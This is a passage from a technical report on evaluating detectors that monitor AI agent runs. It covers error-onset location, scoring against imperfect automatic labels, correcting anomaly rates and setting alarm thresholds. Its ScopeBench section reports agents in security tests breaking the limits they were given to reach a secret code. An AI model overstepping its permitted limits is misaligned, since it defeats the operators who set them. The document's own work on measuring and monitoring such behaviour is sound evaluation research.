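This correction is reasonable if most onsets come early, but it wouldn't suit every collection of runs. In LongRCA Bench, the median run has 145 steps and the median onset is 48 steps before the end, so many onsets come well after the start. A strong preference for early steps could reduce accuracy there. It could also make a detector seem better at finding causes when it has only learned where they usually occur.

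### Help from the correct answer and later steps

The correct answer is often available to a developer debugging a benchmark, but not to a detector in ordinary use. In Who&When, providing it on the short runs raised the accuracy of the step-by-step procedure by 10 points and of binary search by 7, but slightly lowered the accuracy of reading everything at once. On the hand-built system's runs, it changed each procedure's result by at most one run. These results don't quite support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the answer helped every procedure in every case.

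The correct answer probably helps the judge most when an agent states a wrong fact that the judge can check against it. It helps less when the agent has a poor plan, because many plans could lead to the same answer. In the address-change run, knowing that the correct account was 2047 would make step 4 easy to identify, but an operator who already knew that would have little need for a detector.

Most of these methods also have an advantage over live detectors because they can use steps that come after the onset. Zhu and colleagues replaced the part of StepFinder that reads the run in both directions with one that reads only forwards. Accuracy fell from 29.6% to 25.9% on the short runs and from 23.0% to 9.2% on the hand-built ones. Another layer could still compare each step with later ones, so a live version might do even worse.

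The step-by-step search is closest to live use, since it judges each step without waiting for the rest of the run. But the definition of onset in LongRCA Bench can't be applied live, because it depends on whether anyone repairs the error later. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and say live detection needs separate tests of timing and false alarms.

### When the run may have no onset

TracerTraj and LongRCA Bench, like Who&When, contain only failed runs, and most of the methods tested on them cannot label a run as error-free. Jiang and colleagues print an all-at-once prompt in which the model must name the agent that made an error and the step where it occurred, which presupposes an error. StepFinder and ASCon always choose the step with the highest score.

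Adding a threshold to these scores may not solve the problem. StepFinder was trained only to rank the steps within each run. Adding ten points to every score in a run would not change StepFinder's prediction or training loss, so the highest score in a faulty run need not be higher than the highest score in a normal one. ASCon gives each step a separate probability, which is easier to use with a threshold, but it was trained on failed runs and would need testing on normal ones.

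One could instead run a separate detector first and ask for the onset only when it raises an alarm. Suppose the fine-tuned detector from OpenClawBench does the first job, and another method locates the onset in 30% of the anomalous runs it flags. The results for 10,000 runs would be:

| Base rate | Alarms | Anomalous runs among them | Correct onset | Share of alarms with a correct onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
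| 14.8% | 1,825 | 1,203 | 361 | 20% |
| 1% | 804 | 81 | 24 | 3% |

At a 1% base rate, 97 of every 100 alarms would point to the wrong step or to a run without an anomaly. If every alarm triggered a rollback, most rollbacks would interrupt sound work.

The 30% is a guess, because the anomalies a detector flags may be easier or harder to locate than the failures in Who&When. Many would also come from runs that passed their task check, and none of the three collections of failed runs includes such runs. *TrajAD* comes closer to a complete test because it gives the verdict and the step together, and half of its test runs are normal. But its location score leaves out the normal runs, so a false alarm with an invented onset doesn't lower that score.

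## What happens when a detector is scored against imperfect labels

All the scores on OpenClawBench's test split are calculated on the assumption that the automatic labels are correct. The same detectors can also be scored against human judgement on Gold-300, the 300 test runs that two people labelled independently. The table compares the automatic labels with the final human ones.

| | People: anomalous | People: normal | Total |
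| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic label: anomalous | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Automatic label: normal | 0 | 255 | 255 |

The model's labels match the human labels on 93.3% of the runs, mostly because both marked 255 runs as normal. The model's flags are less reliable than that figure implies, since people confirmed only 25 of 45 (56%).

When scored as a detector against human labels, the labelling model has a recall of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 7.3% and an F1 of 0.714. A detector that copied the model's labels would therefore have an F1 of 1.0 against those labels but 0.714 against human labels.

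### Re-scoring the fine-tuned detector

Liu and colleagues compared their detectors' existing verdicts on these 300 runs with the human labels. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 has an F1 of 0.583 on the human labels, compared with 0.729 on the automatic ones. It caught 21 of the 25 real anomalies and raised 26 false alarms.

The 95% interval for this F1 is 0.441 to 0.712. Liu and colleagues drew 300 runs at random from the original 300, with repeats allowed, and recalculated F1. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

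The drop from 0.729 to 0.583 combines three changes, which one can make one at a time:

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Base rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic labels, whole test split | 81.3% | 7.3% | 14.8% | 0.729 |
| Change the base rate | 81.3% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 0.622 |
| Also change the false-alarm rate | 81.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 0.570 |
| Also change recall: human labels, Gold-300 | 84.0% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 0.583 |

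Precision drops mostly because people find fewer anomalies than the labelling model does, and a lower base rate reduces precision. The higher false-alarm rate lowers precision by about 0.05, and the change in recall has little effect. These contributions vary slightly with the order in which the changes are made, but the base rate always has the largest effect.

The rise in the false-alarm rate could be due to chance. With 26 false alarms among 275 normal runs, the true rate could be from about 6.5% to 13.5%, which includes the original 7.3%. Recall is even less certain, because catching 21 of 25 anomalous runs is compatible with a true recall from about 65% to 94%.

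Gold-300 is also not a fresh test, because its runs come from the split that Liu and colleagues say they used to help choose the final detector.

### How the labelling guide changes the ranking

The fine-tuned Gemma 3 scored 0.302 higher than GPT-5.4 on the automatic labels, but GPT-5.4 was given only a minimal instruction. Liu and colleagues also ran several models on Gold-300 with the full labelling guide in the prompt. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

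| Detector | Prompt | Anomalies found, of 25 | False alarms, of 275 | F1 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | Guide | 21 | 10 | 0.750 (0.604–0.862) |
| MiniMax-M3, untrained | Guide | 25 | 21 | 0.704 (0.567–0.816) |
| Granite 4.1, fine-tuned | Guide | 21 | 18 | 0.656 (0.500–0.781) |
| Kimi-K3, untrained | Guide | 20 | 22 | 0.597 (0.444–0.725) |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | Short | 21 | 26 | 0.583 (0.441–0.712) |
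| GPT-5.4, untrained | Guide | 22 | 32 | 0.557 (0.416–0.683) |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | Short | 21 | 101 | 0.286 (0.188–0.378) |

With the guide, GPT-5.4 almost matches the fine-tuned detector, and three other untrained models score higher than it does. So the headline result, that a small fine-tuned model clearly beats a frontier model, doesn't hold when the frontier model is told what counts as an anomaly.

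The guide closed the gap, not the change of labels. With the short prompt, GPT-5.4 trails the fine-tuned Gemma 3 detector by 0.297 on the human labels, nearly the same as on the automatic labels. Adding the guide raises GPT-5.4's score by 0.271, with an interval of 0.181 to 0.360. It raises Gemma 3's score by only 0.043, with an interval that includes zero. The gain is probably small because Gemma 3 had already learned most of the guide from its training labels.

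The order at the top of the table is much less certain than the effect of the guide. The intervals overlap heavily, and Gemma 4 31B has the best result of 29 combinations of model, prompt and settings, so its score probably includes some luck. Without the guide, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.276 in one run and 0.448 in another. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 scored 0.557 instead of 0.583 when Liu and colleagues ran it on different software, so a difference of a few hundredths means little.

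Judged by people, Gemma 4 31B did better than the automatic labels, but a test against those labels would have penalised it for disagreeing with them. It flagged 31 runs and the labelling model flagged 45, so the test would have counted at least 14 "misses", including at least ten runs that people considered normal.

### Random errors don't cancel out

Random labelling mistakes don't average out over a large test set when anomalies are rare, because there are many more normal runs to mislabel. Suppose that 25 of 300 runs are anomalous and a labeller mislabels a random 5% of all runs. On average, the labeller marks about one anomalous run as normal and about 14 normal runs as anomalous. Against these labels, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 63% and an F1 of 0.76.

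The effect on each measure depends on the direction of the label errors. Let R and F be the detector's true recall and false-alarm rate. Let v be the share of runs labelled anomalous that really are, and u the share of runs labelled normal that are in fact anomalous. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, then

measured recall = vR + (1 − v)F

measured false-alarm rate = uR + (1 − u)F

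The first formula holds because the runs labelled anomalous include both real anomalies, which the detector flags at rate R, and mislabelled normal runs, which it flags at rate F. The second formula works the same way for runs labelled normal.

| Unrelated label errors | Measured recall | Measured precision | Measured false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal runs labelled anomalous | Too low | Slightly too high | Correct |
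| Anomalous runs labelled normal | Correct | Too low | Too high |

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of the second row. A fifth of patients have typhoid, and the reference test misses half of them but never gives a false positive. A new test that detects 80% of cases is correctly scored as detecting 80%. But its false-positive rate appears to be 17.8% when the true rate works out to 10%, because some of its apparent false positives are patients with typhoid whom the reference test missed.

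If the new test and the reference test tend to detect the same patients, the new one looks much better than it is, because hard cases that both miss aren't counted as errors. With a correlation of 0.4 between the tests among people with the disease, the new test's apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 96%.

### When the detector repeats the labeller's mistakes

The labelling model's errors in Gold-300 are systematic, since all 20 are false flags. Their effect on a detector's score depends on whether the detector makes the same errors. In the next table, the fine-tuned detector always has 21 hits and 26 false alarms when scored against the human labels. The only thing that changes is how many of those false alarms are also false flags by the labelling model.

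| | Human labels | Automatic labels, unrelated mistakes | Automatic labels, greatest possible overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 84% | 51% | 91% |
| Precision | 45% | 49% | 87% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| F1 | 0.583 | 0.498 | 0.891 |

The same detector can therefore look slightly worse than it is or far better. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that a classifier often looks less accurate than it is when its errors are unrelated to those in the reference labels, but looks more accurate when the errors are strongly related. It adds that one usually can't assume the errors are unrelated when the classifier and the reference depend on the same process. A detector trained on a labeller's output is an example.

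The published results allow a rough estimate of how many of the labeller's false flags the detector repeated. If 56% of the 391 automatic anomalies in the test split are real, there are about 217 real ones and 174 false flags. The detector found 84% of the real anomalies in Gold-300, and at that rate it would find about 182 in the whole split. But it flagged 318 of the 391, so the other 136 would be false flags, or about 78% of the labeller's total. By comparison, the detector flagged 7.3% of the runs labelled normal.

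Liu and colleagues note that detectors trained on these labels inherit the labelling model's tendencies. The estimate is consistent with that but doesn't prove that training is the cause. GPT-5.4 never trained on the labels, yet with the short prompt it has the same recall as the fine-tuned detector on both sets of labels, so the same calculation gives it the same 78%. Some of the disputed runs are probably borderline cases that several models flag as suspicious.

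This may also explain why switching to human labels hardly changed the gap between the two detectors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other didn't. If both detectors repeat most of the labeller's false flags, the comparison between them can be fairly accurate even though both scores are wrong.

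It is tempting to correct a detector's recall by rearranging the formula for unrelated errors. For the fine-tuned detector, this gives

R = (0.813 − 0.444 × 0.073) / 0.556 = 1.41

A recall of 141% is impossible, so the assumption that the errors are unrelated must be badly wrong here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several correction methods on simulated data and found that all performed poorly when the test's errors were related to the reference's. It is safer to measure a detector's recall by having people label a sample of runs and scoring the detector on those.

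### Correcting the anomaly rate with Rogan-Gladen

Correcting the base rate is easier, because one only needs to know how the labelling model errs, not whether a detector errs on the same runs. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for disease screening. Let p be the share of runs that the model flags, s its recall and f its false-alarm rate, both measured against people. The estimated true rate is

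θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

If there were no anomalies, the model would flag a share f of the runs, and if every run were anomalous, it would flag a share s. The formula measures how far p lies between the two. On the test split, p is 0.148, and Gold-300 gives s = 1 and f = 20/275 = 0.073. So

θ = (0.148 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) = 0.081

The true anomaly rate by human standards is therefore about 8.1%, not 14.8%.

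The correction depends heavily on f when anomalies are rare. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. A validation study found one false positive among 32 women without HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because 32 women are too few to measure a small false-positive rate. The formula can also give a negative result. If the labelling model flagged only 5% of the runs in a new deployment, the estimate would be about −2.5%, which would mean that the assumed 7.3% false-alarm rate was too high for those runs or that chance had contributed.

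### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a more general method for combining a model's predictions with a small set of real measurements. For an anomaly rate, it takes the model's rate on the large set and subtracts the model's average error on the human-labelled set. The labelling model over-flagged 20 of 300 runs and missed none, so its average error is 20/300, or 0.067:

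θ = 0.148 − 0.067 = 0.081

This is also 8.1%. Both formulas strictly require the large set and the human-labelled set to be separate, but Gold-300 is part of the test split. Excluding its runs when calculating the 14.8% changes neither result after rounding.

The method's guarantee holds even if the model is poor, provided the model has not learned from the runs used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that otherwise the model's errors look too small and the interval becomes too narrow. The labelling model meets this condition, as far as the published procedure shows. The fine-tuned detector, if used instead, would violate it if corrected with human labels on its own training runs, which make up 24 of the 140 runs in the second human audit.

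A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the model's flagging rates on the two sets:

θ = human rate + λ × (p on the large set − p on the human-labelled set)

The best λ here is about 0.49, close to the 56% of flags that people confirmed, because an extra flag is evidence of only about half an anomaly. The ordinary method sets λ = 1, which counts every flag as a full anomaly before subtracting the average error.

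The next table compares the methods, using the 2,346 test runs outside Gold-300 as the large set. The intervals use a normal approximation. The last column gives the average estimate from applying the Gold-300 corrections unchanged to a deployment where only 2% of runs are anomalous.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Average estimate when the true rate is 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic labels, uncorrected | 14.7% | 13.3–16.2% | 9.1% |
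| 300 human labels alone | 8.3% | 5.2–11.5% | 8.3% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.1% | 4.6–11.5% | 2.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.1% | 4.9–11.2% | 2.5% |
| PPI++ | 8.2% | 5.9–10.5% | 5.4% |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval contains none of the corrected estimates. Adding more automatic labels would narrow the interval further without making the estimate more accurate.

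Rogan-Gladen and ordinary prediction-powered inference give intervals no narrower than the 300 human labels give alone. The labelling model's errors are so noisy that its more than 2,000 automatic labels add nothing to either estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for a Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone. PPI++ does help on OpenClawBench, where its interval is about as narrow as 550 human labels would give.

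Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their proofs assume that people label a random sample of runs.

But Lee and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the anomaly rate changes after the human labelling, and that Rogan-Gladen then has the advantage because it needs only s and f to stay the same. The last column of the table shows the difference. PPI++ is the most precise method on the original data but the worst of the three corrections on the new deployment, because it relies most on the old human rate. An operator who wants one estimate for the current data should probably use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is better for following the rate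 over several months, provided that people occasionally check whether the labelling model's error rates have changed.

### Error rates that change from one agent to another

The labelling model may also make different mistakes on different agents. Suppose 8% of runs are anomalous for each of two agents, but the model wrongly flags 5% of the first agent's normal runs and 10% of the second's. Correcting both agents' results with the pooled false-positive rate of 7.3% would give anomaly rates of 5.7% and 10.7%. The second agent's rate would appear almost twice as high as the first's, although the true rates are equal. Gold-300 has only 50 runs per agent, too few to rule out differences of this size.

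*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem with language models that grade answers. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as J, its recall s minus its false-alarm rate f. A mismatch in error rates causes a bias proportional to 1/J, so shared corrections are most dangerous with weak judges. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one such comparison, a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

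The OpenClawBench labeller has a J of 0.93, so its corrected rates are fairly stable, but a high J doesn't prevent the error in the example with two agents. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before using the same correction for them all. Even if the interval for the difference in J between models includes zero, the difference may be large enough to matter.

### ScopeBench's audited correction

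*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applies a Rogan-Gladen correction to real agent runs. The benchmark measures how often agents doing security tests break the limits they were given. An agent can reach the secret code at the end of each task only by breaking a limit, so any run that submits the code must contain a violation. A program found 227 such runs among 1,440. A language-model judge read the other 1,213 and flagged 331.

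To find the judge's error rates, a security expert labelled 50 of the flagged runs and 50 of the others without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the other 50 runs. The judge had therefore flagged 14 of the 64 runs in which the expert found no violation. This 22% isn't a valid estimate of the false-alarm rate, because flagged runs make up half of the sample but only 27% of the runs that the judge read.

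Weighting the sampled runs corrects this. Each flagged run in the sample represents 331/50, or about 6.6 runs, and each unflagged one represents 882/50, or about 17.6. The 14 false flags therefore represent about 93 runs and the 50 sound unflagged runs represent 882, so the false-alarm rate is 93/975, or 9.5%.

With this rate and a recall of 100%, the correction reduces the estimated number of violations from 558 to about 465. The share of runs that stayed within the limits rises from 70.0% to 77.4% for the agent using Claude Opus 4.8, and from 34.4% to 38.1% for the one using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking of the eight agents doesn't change, but the correction uses the same two error rates for all of them, so it can't show whether the judge was harsher on some agents than on others.

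Using the same false-alarm rate for every agent can make the correction unreliable, as it may for an agent using Trinity Large Thinking. The judge flagged 16 of the 172 runs in which this agent submitted no code. That is 9.3%, just below the assumed false-alarm rate of 9.5%, so the formula gives a negative number, which Caldwell and colleagues raise to zero. In effect, the correction treats all 16 flags as false. If 72% of this agent's flags were right, as in the whole audit, 11 or 12 would be real violations. The audit is too small to show which assumption is closer for this agent.

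Correcting a violation count with error rates from different runs can hide real violations. On the 100 runs labelled earlier for *ScopeJudge*, the judge's false-alarm rate was 34.6%. Using that rate in the correction would have given zero violations among all 1,213 runs, because the judge flagged only 27% of them. Yet in 46 of the 1,213 runs, the secret code appeared in a tool's response, so the agent had certainly broken a limit. Caldwell and colleagues were right to audit the new runs instead of reusing the old rates. They present the corrected figures only as a check on their main results.

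The 100% recall is also uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, the detector would have missed around 50 violations among the 882, and recall would be about 82%. A second expert might also have judged some runs differently.

### Auditing only the flagged runs

Operators often have people check only the runs that raise an alarm, since those need attention anyway. This is enough to estimate precision, but it can't show how many anomalies the detector missed. If every checked run has an alarm, the measured recall and false-alarm rate are both 100%, however good or bad the detector is.

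Auditing a few unflagged runs as well doesn't solve the problem unless the evaluation accounts for how the audited runs were chosen. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer.

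| | Biopsied patients only | Weighted to all 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers among abnormal scans | 50 | 67 |
| Cancers among normal scans | 5 | 50 |
| Recall | 91% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 42% | 9% |

The weighted column is based on the assumption that the biopsied patients resemble the others with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans have cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans has cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400. The simple calculation counts only five of those 50, so it makes the scan look much better at finding cancer. It also makes the scan look much worse at clearing healthy people.

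Another shortcut is to have people label the flagged runs and treat the rest as normal unless a user complains. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A mistake such as writing to the wrong customer's record might never lead to a complaint, so if the detector missed it, the run would count as correctly passed.

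The remedy is a stratified sample. Before anyone reads the runs, the evaluator divides them into groups, draws a random sample from each group and records the share drawn. Each audited run is then weighted by one divided by that share. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses the same kind of weights to resample the checked cases, producing a dataset that can be analysed in the ordinary way. Like the cancer calculation, this requires the weights to account for everything relevant that affected which cases were checked. That is easy to ensure when the evaluator draws the sample at random, but hard when reviewers pick the runs that look interesting.

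For the OpenClawBench test split, four groups would be useful:

| Detector | Automatic label | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | Anomalous | 318 |
| Flags | Normal | 164 |
| Passes | Anomalous | 73 |
| Passes | Normal | 2,091 |

The 73 runs that only the labelling model flagged are a good place to look for anomalies the detector missed. They include all four that it missed in Gold-300, because the labelling model missed none of the anomalies there. Reviewers could read all 73, so they would not need to extrapolate from a sample.

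Reviewers also need to read a large sample of the 2,091 runs that both models passed, because only people can find anomalies that both models missed. If they read 75 of these runs, each one represents about 28, so finding one anomaly instead of none could lower the estimated recall by around ten points. Weighting has this weakness in general. The study with the cancer example found that corrections for verification bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives. A good detector produces few false negatives, so its recall will be hard to measure without many human labels.

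Weighting also can't correct for a change in how people judge runs. In the 140-run audit, where most runs were flagged, people seem to have been more inclined to see an anomaly than in Gold-300. Even after weighting each anomaly type by its frequency in the test split, the audit gives an anomaly rate of 12.7%, compared with about 8% from Gold-300. Mixing the audited runs into a larger batch of ordinary ones would reduce this effect, but people would have to read more runs.

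## Choosing the alarm threshold with few human-checked runs

A few hundred human-checked runs are enough to correct an estimated anomaly rate. Setting an alarm threshold with them is harder, because the threshold slightly overfits the runs used to choose it. Testing the detector on those same runs then makes it look better than it is.

### Getting a score from a one-word answer

Setting a threshold requires a numeric score, but many detectors output a word such as "normal". One way to get a score is to use token probabilities, which a language model assigns to every possible word or symbol before it outputs one. The fine-tuned OpenClawBench detector chooses among six symbols, five of which stand for anomalies, so anyone who runs it can use the sum of those five probabilities as the score.

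Suppose the detector gives a run a probability of 0.40 for "normal", 0.35 for a capability gap and 0.25 for an unresolved ambiguity. It outputs "normal" because that is the most likely single answer, but the probabilities of the two anomaly symbols add up to 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 on that sum would raise an alarm. An operator who can read the probabilities can move this threshold to change the false-alarm rate without retraining the detector.

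The probabilities should come from a model that judges the run. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared two scores for maths solutions by Mistral-7B, a small language model. One was a separate checking model's probability that each step was right, and the other was Mistral's confidence in the words it wrote. With a false-alarm target of 30%, the checking model's score caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while Mistral's confidence caught about half.

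Another way is to ask the detector for a rating, such as a number from 0 to 100. This works even when a model's token probabilities aren't available, but the model may use only a few of the possible ratings. Mistral Small, for example, used only 0 and 100, so every threshold in between would give the same alarms.

Another way to get a score is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of "anomalous" answers. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a version called simulated annotators, in which each prompt includes examples of a different person's judgements. Asking ten times costs ten times as much as asking once and allows only 11 different scores. The share also measures how consistent the answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong.

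For a threshold to work, a score has to rank anomalous runs above normal ones, but it doesn't have to be an accurate probability. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested small, fast models whose makers present their output, a number between 0 and 1, as a probability. One of the six datasets was ATBench, the collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. The runs were sorted into ten groups by score, and the calibration gap in the table is the average difference between the scores in a group and the group's actual share of unsafe runs.

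| Model, on 250 ATBench runs | Calibration gap | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.076 | 0.768 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.230 | 0.842 |
| Kev-0.8B, as released | 0.255 | 0.457 |
| Kev-0.8B, fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.938 |

GPT-6-Luna's scores are much less accurate as probabilities than Jev's, but they rank the runs better. A well-chosen threshold can compensate for scores that are all too high, but no threshold can make the released version of Kev useful, because it ranks runs slightly worse than chance. Calibration on one dataset is also a poor guide to calibration on another. Jev's calibration gap ranges from 0.034 on a set of chat prompts to 0.290 on a document-ranking task.

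### A flag rate that matches the base rate

The current version of the OpenClawBench paper describes the share of runs a detector flags as only a diagnostic. This is more accurate than the first version, which treated detectors as better calibrated the closer that share came to the share of anomalies. A detector that flagged a random 14.8% of the test runs would match the share of anomalies, but only 14.8% of its flags would be right.

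When the number of flags equals the number of anomalies, we can conclude only that the detector has as many misses as false alarms. Liu and colleagues, for example, retrained their detector without any runs by the GPT-OSS-20B agent and tested it on 455 of that agent's runs. In the first version of their paper, they reported that it flagged 16.0% of these runs, the same share that had an anomaly label, and took the match as a sign that calibration had carried over to the new agent. With an F1 of 0.767, those figures imply that 56 of the 73 flags were correct, 17 were false alarms, and the detector missed 17 anomalies.

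That may be a good operating point, but it would be a strange choice for an operator who considers a miss 40 times as bad as a false alarm. The flagged share is also easy to change without making the detector better at ranking runs. For example, the rebalanced training mix raised it from 12.4% to 18.2% of the test split by adding both hits and false alarms.

Matching the flagged share to the automatic base rate of 14.8% would also produce many false alarms. Only about 8% of the runs are anomalous by human standards, so at least 45% of the flags would be wrong.

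### Many automatic labels or few human ones

A threshold based on thousands of automatic labels depends little on which runs happen to be in the sample. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 5% of the normal runs in a sample score above it. If the sample is the 2,255 test runs that the labelling model called normal, the true false-alarm rate among runs of that kind is probably between 4% and 6%. With the 275 normal runs in Gold-300, it could be from about 3% to 8%.

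But the larger set leaves out normal runs that the labelling model wrongly flagged. The model made this mistake on 20 of the 275 normal runs in Gold-300, probably the most suspicious-looking ones. If the detector flags half of such runs and 5% of the other normal runs, its real false-alarm rate is about 8%. Adding more automatic labels would narrow the 4–6% range without correcting for the missing runs.

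Human labels on a random sample avoid this bias, at least if the labellers agree with the operator about what deserves an alarm. But each time someone tunes on the labels, they become less useful for testing. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on Gold-300, each with a true false-alarm rate of 5% and independent errors. The best of the 20 would have a measured rate of about 2.7% on average, by luck alone. Luck has less effect when choosing among thresholds for a single detector, because neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same runs, but the best-scoring one will still tend to look better than it is.

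### OpenClawBench's change of advice

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues recommended using the human-audited runs both for threshold sweeps, in which an evaluator scores a detector at many thresholds, and for measuring how well a detector agrees with people. Elsewhere in that version, they allowed evaluators to choose the threshold on either the audited runs or a separate validation split, as long as they reported which they used.

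Neither the first version nor the current one reports a sweep of its own. In the first version, each detector gave a single answer per run, and the paper left scoring the detectors against the human verdicts for later work. The current version tells evaluators to choose thresholds on a validation split separate from Gold-300.

The new advice is better because Gold-300 is now the human-labelled test set. Liu and colleagues score detectors on it, and choosing a threshold on the same 300 runs would inflate those scores. But the change removes the easiest source of human labels for choosing a threshold. Outside Gold-300, people have checked only the 140 runs in the second audit. Only 37 of these are normal, and 12 of those were included because the labelling model had wrongly flagged them. A validation split from the rest of the dataset would therefore have automatic labels and their bias, so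 choosing an unbiased threshold requires more human-checked runs.

### How many runs a claim needs

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n normal runs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%. So if a detector raises no false alarms on 59 normal runs, one can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%. Claiming a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 normal runs without a false alarm, and claiming one below 0.1% takes 2,995. In general, zero false alarms on n normal runs supports a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

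Each false alarm raises the number of runs required:

| False alarms observed | Normal runs needed to support a rate below 5% | Normal runs needed to support a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Gold-300 has 275 normal runs, so even zero false alarms on them would support only a false-alarm rate below about 1.1%. No detector has come close to that. Gemma 4 31B, which had the best F1, raised ten false alarms, which supports a rate below about 6%. Even that bound is too optimistic because its result was the best of 29.

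Measuring recall takes far more checking, because only anomalous runs count towards it. The fine-tuned detector caught 21 of Gold-300's 25 anomalies, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 65% to 94%. Measuring a recall of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 anomalies. At Gold-300's anomaly rate, people would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen runs to find that many, which would take 250 hours at five minutes per run. At a 1% anomaly rate, they would have to read about 25,000 runs.

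An operator with few human labels can therefore often get a firm limit on false alarms but only a rough idea of how many anomalies the detector misses.

### Propose, select, confirm

The two kinds of labels work best in sequence. Suppose an operator has 600 randomly chosen, human-checked runs and wants to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5% per run. If about 8% of runs are anomalous, splitting the 600 in half gives about 275 normal runs and 25 anomalous ones in each half.

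1. Fix the detector, its prompt, the definition of an anomaly and the target. If the detector checks each run repeatedly, use the highest score in the run.
2. Score a large set of automatically labelled runs that the detector didn't train on. Pick a handful of thresholds that cover the useful range, such as those with automatic false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%.
3. Compare these thresholds on the first human-checked part. Choose the one that catches the most anomalies while keeping false alarms comfortably below the target.
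4. Test that one threshold, once, on the second part. Accept it if there are at most seven false alarms among the 275 normal runs.
5. Report the false-alarm rate and recall from the second part, with their intervals.

Seven in 275 is about 2.5%, half the 5% target, so the operator needs to leave a wide margin at step 3. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 3% meets the target but would pass step 4 only about 42% of the time. One with a true rate of 2% would pass about 81% of the time.

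If the threshold fails, testing another on the same 275 runs makes it more likely that a bad threshold will pass by luck. The operator needs either fresh runs or a method that accounts for several attempts from the start. Automatic labels cannot weaken the final guarantee in this procedure, because the last step tests the threshold against human judgement. If the labels are badly biased, however, the proposed thresholds will be poor, and the operator will end up with low recall or no acceptable threshold.

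If an operator has set a penalty for each kind of error, or a limit on alerts per day, only the rule in step 3 changes. The confirmation can test a different target, but it must still use runs that were not used to choose the threshold.

### Neyman–Pearson classification

Three statistical methods add a formal guarantee to the selection step. The first, Neyman–Pearson classification, sets a hard limit on the kind of error that matters most. For a detector, this can mean capping the false-alarm rate and then missing as few anomalies as possible within that cap.

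The standard way to do this with a finite sample is the umbrella algorithm, which Tong and colleagues published in 2018. As *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) explains, it keeps the true false-alarm rate within the target with high probability. The evaluator takes normal runs that the detector didn't train on and sorts them by score. The algorithm then finds the lowest score that is safe to use as the threshold. With n normal runs, a threshold with r of them above it is safe if

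P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r) ≤ δ

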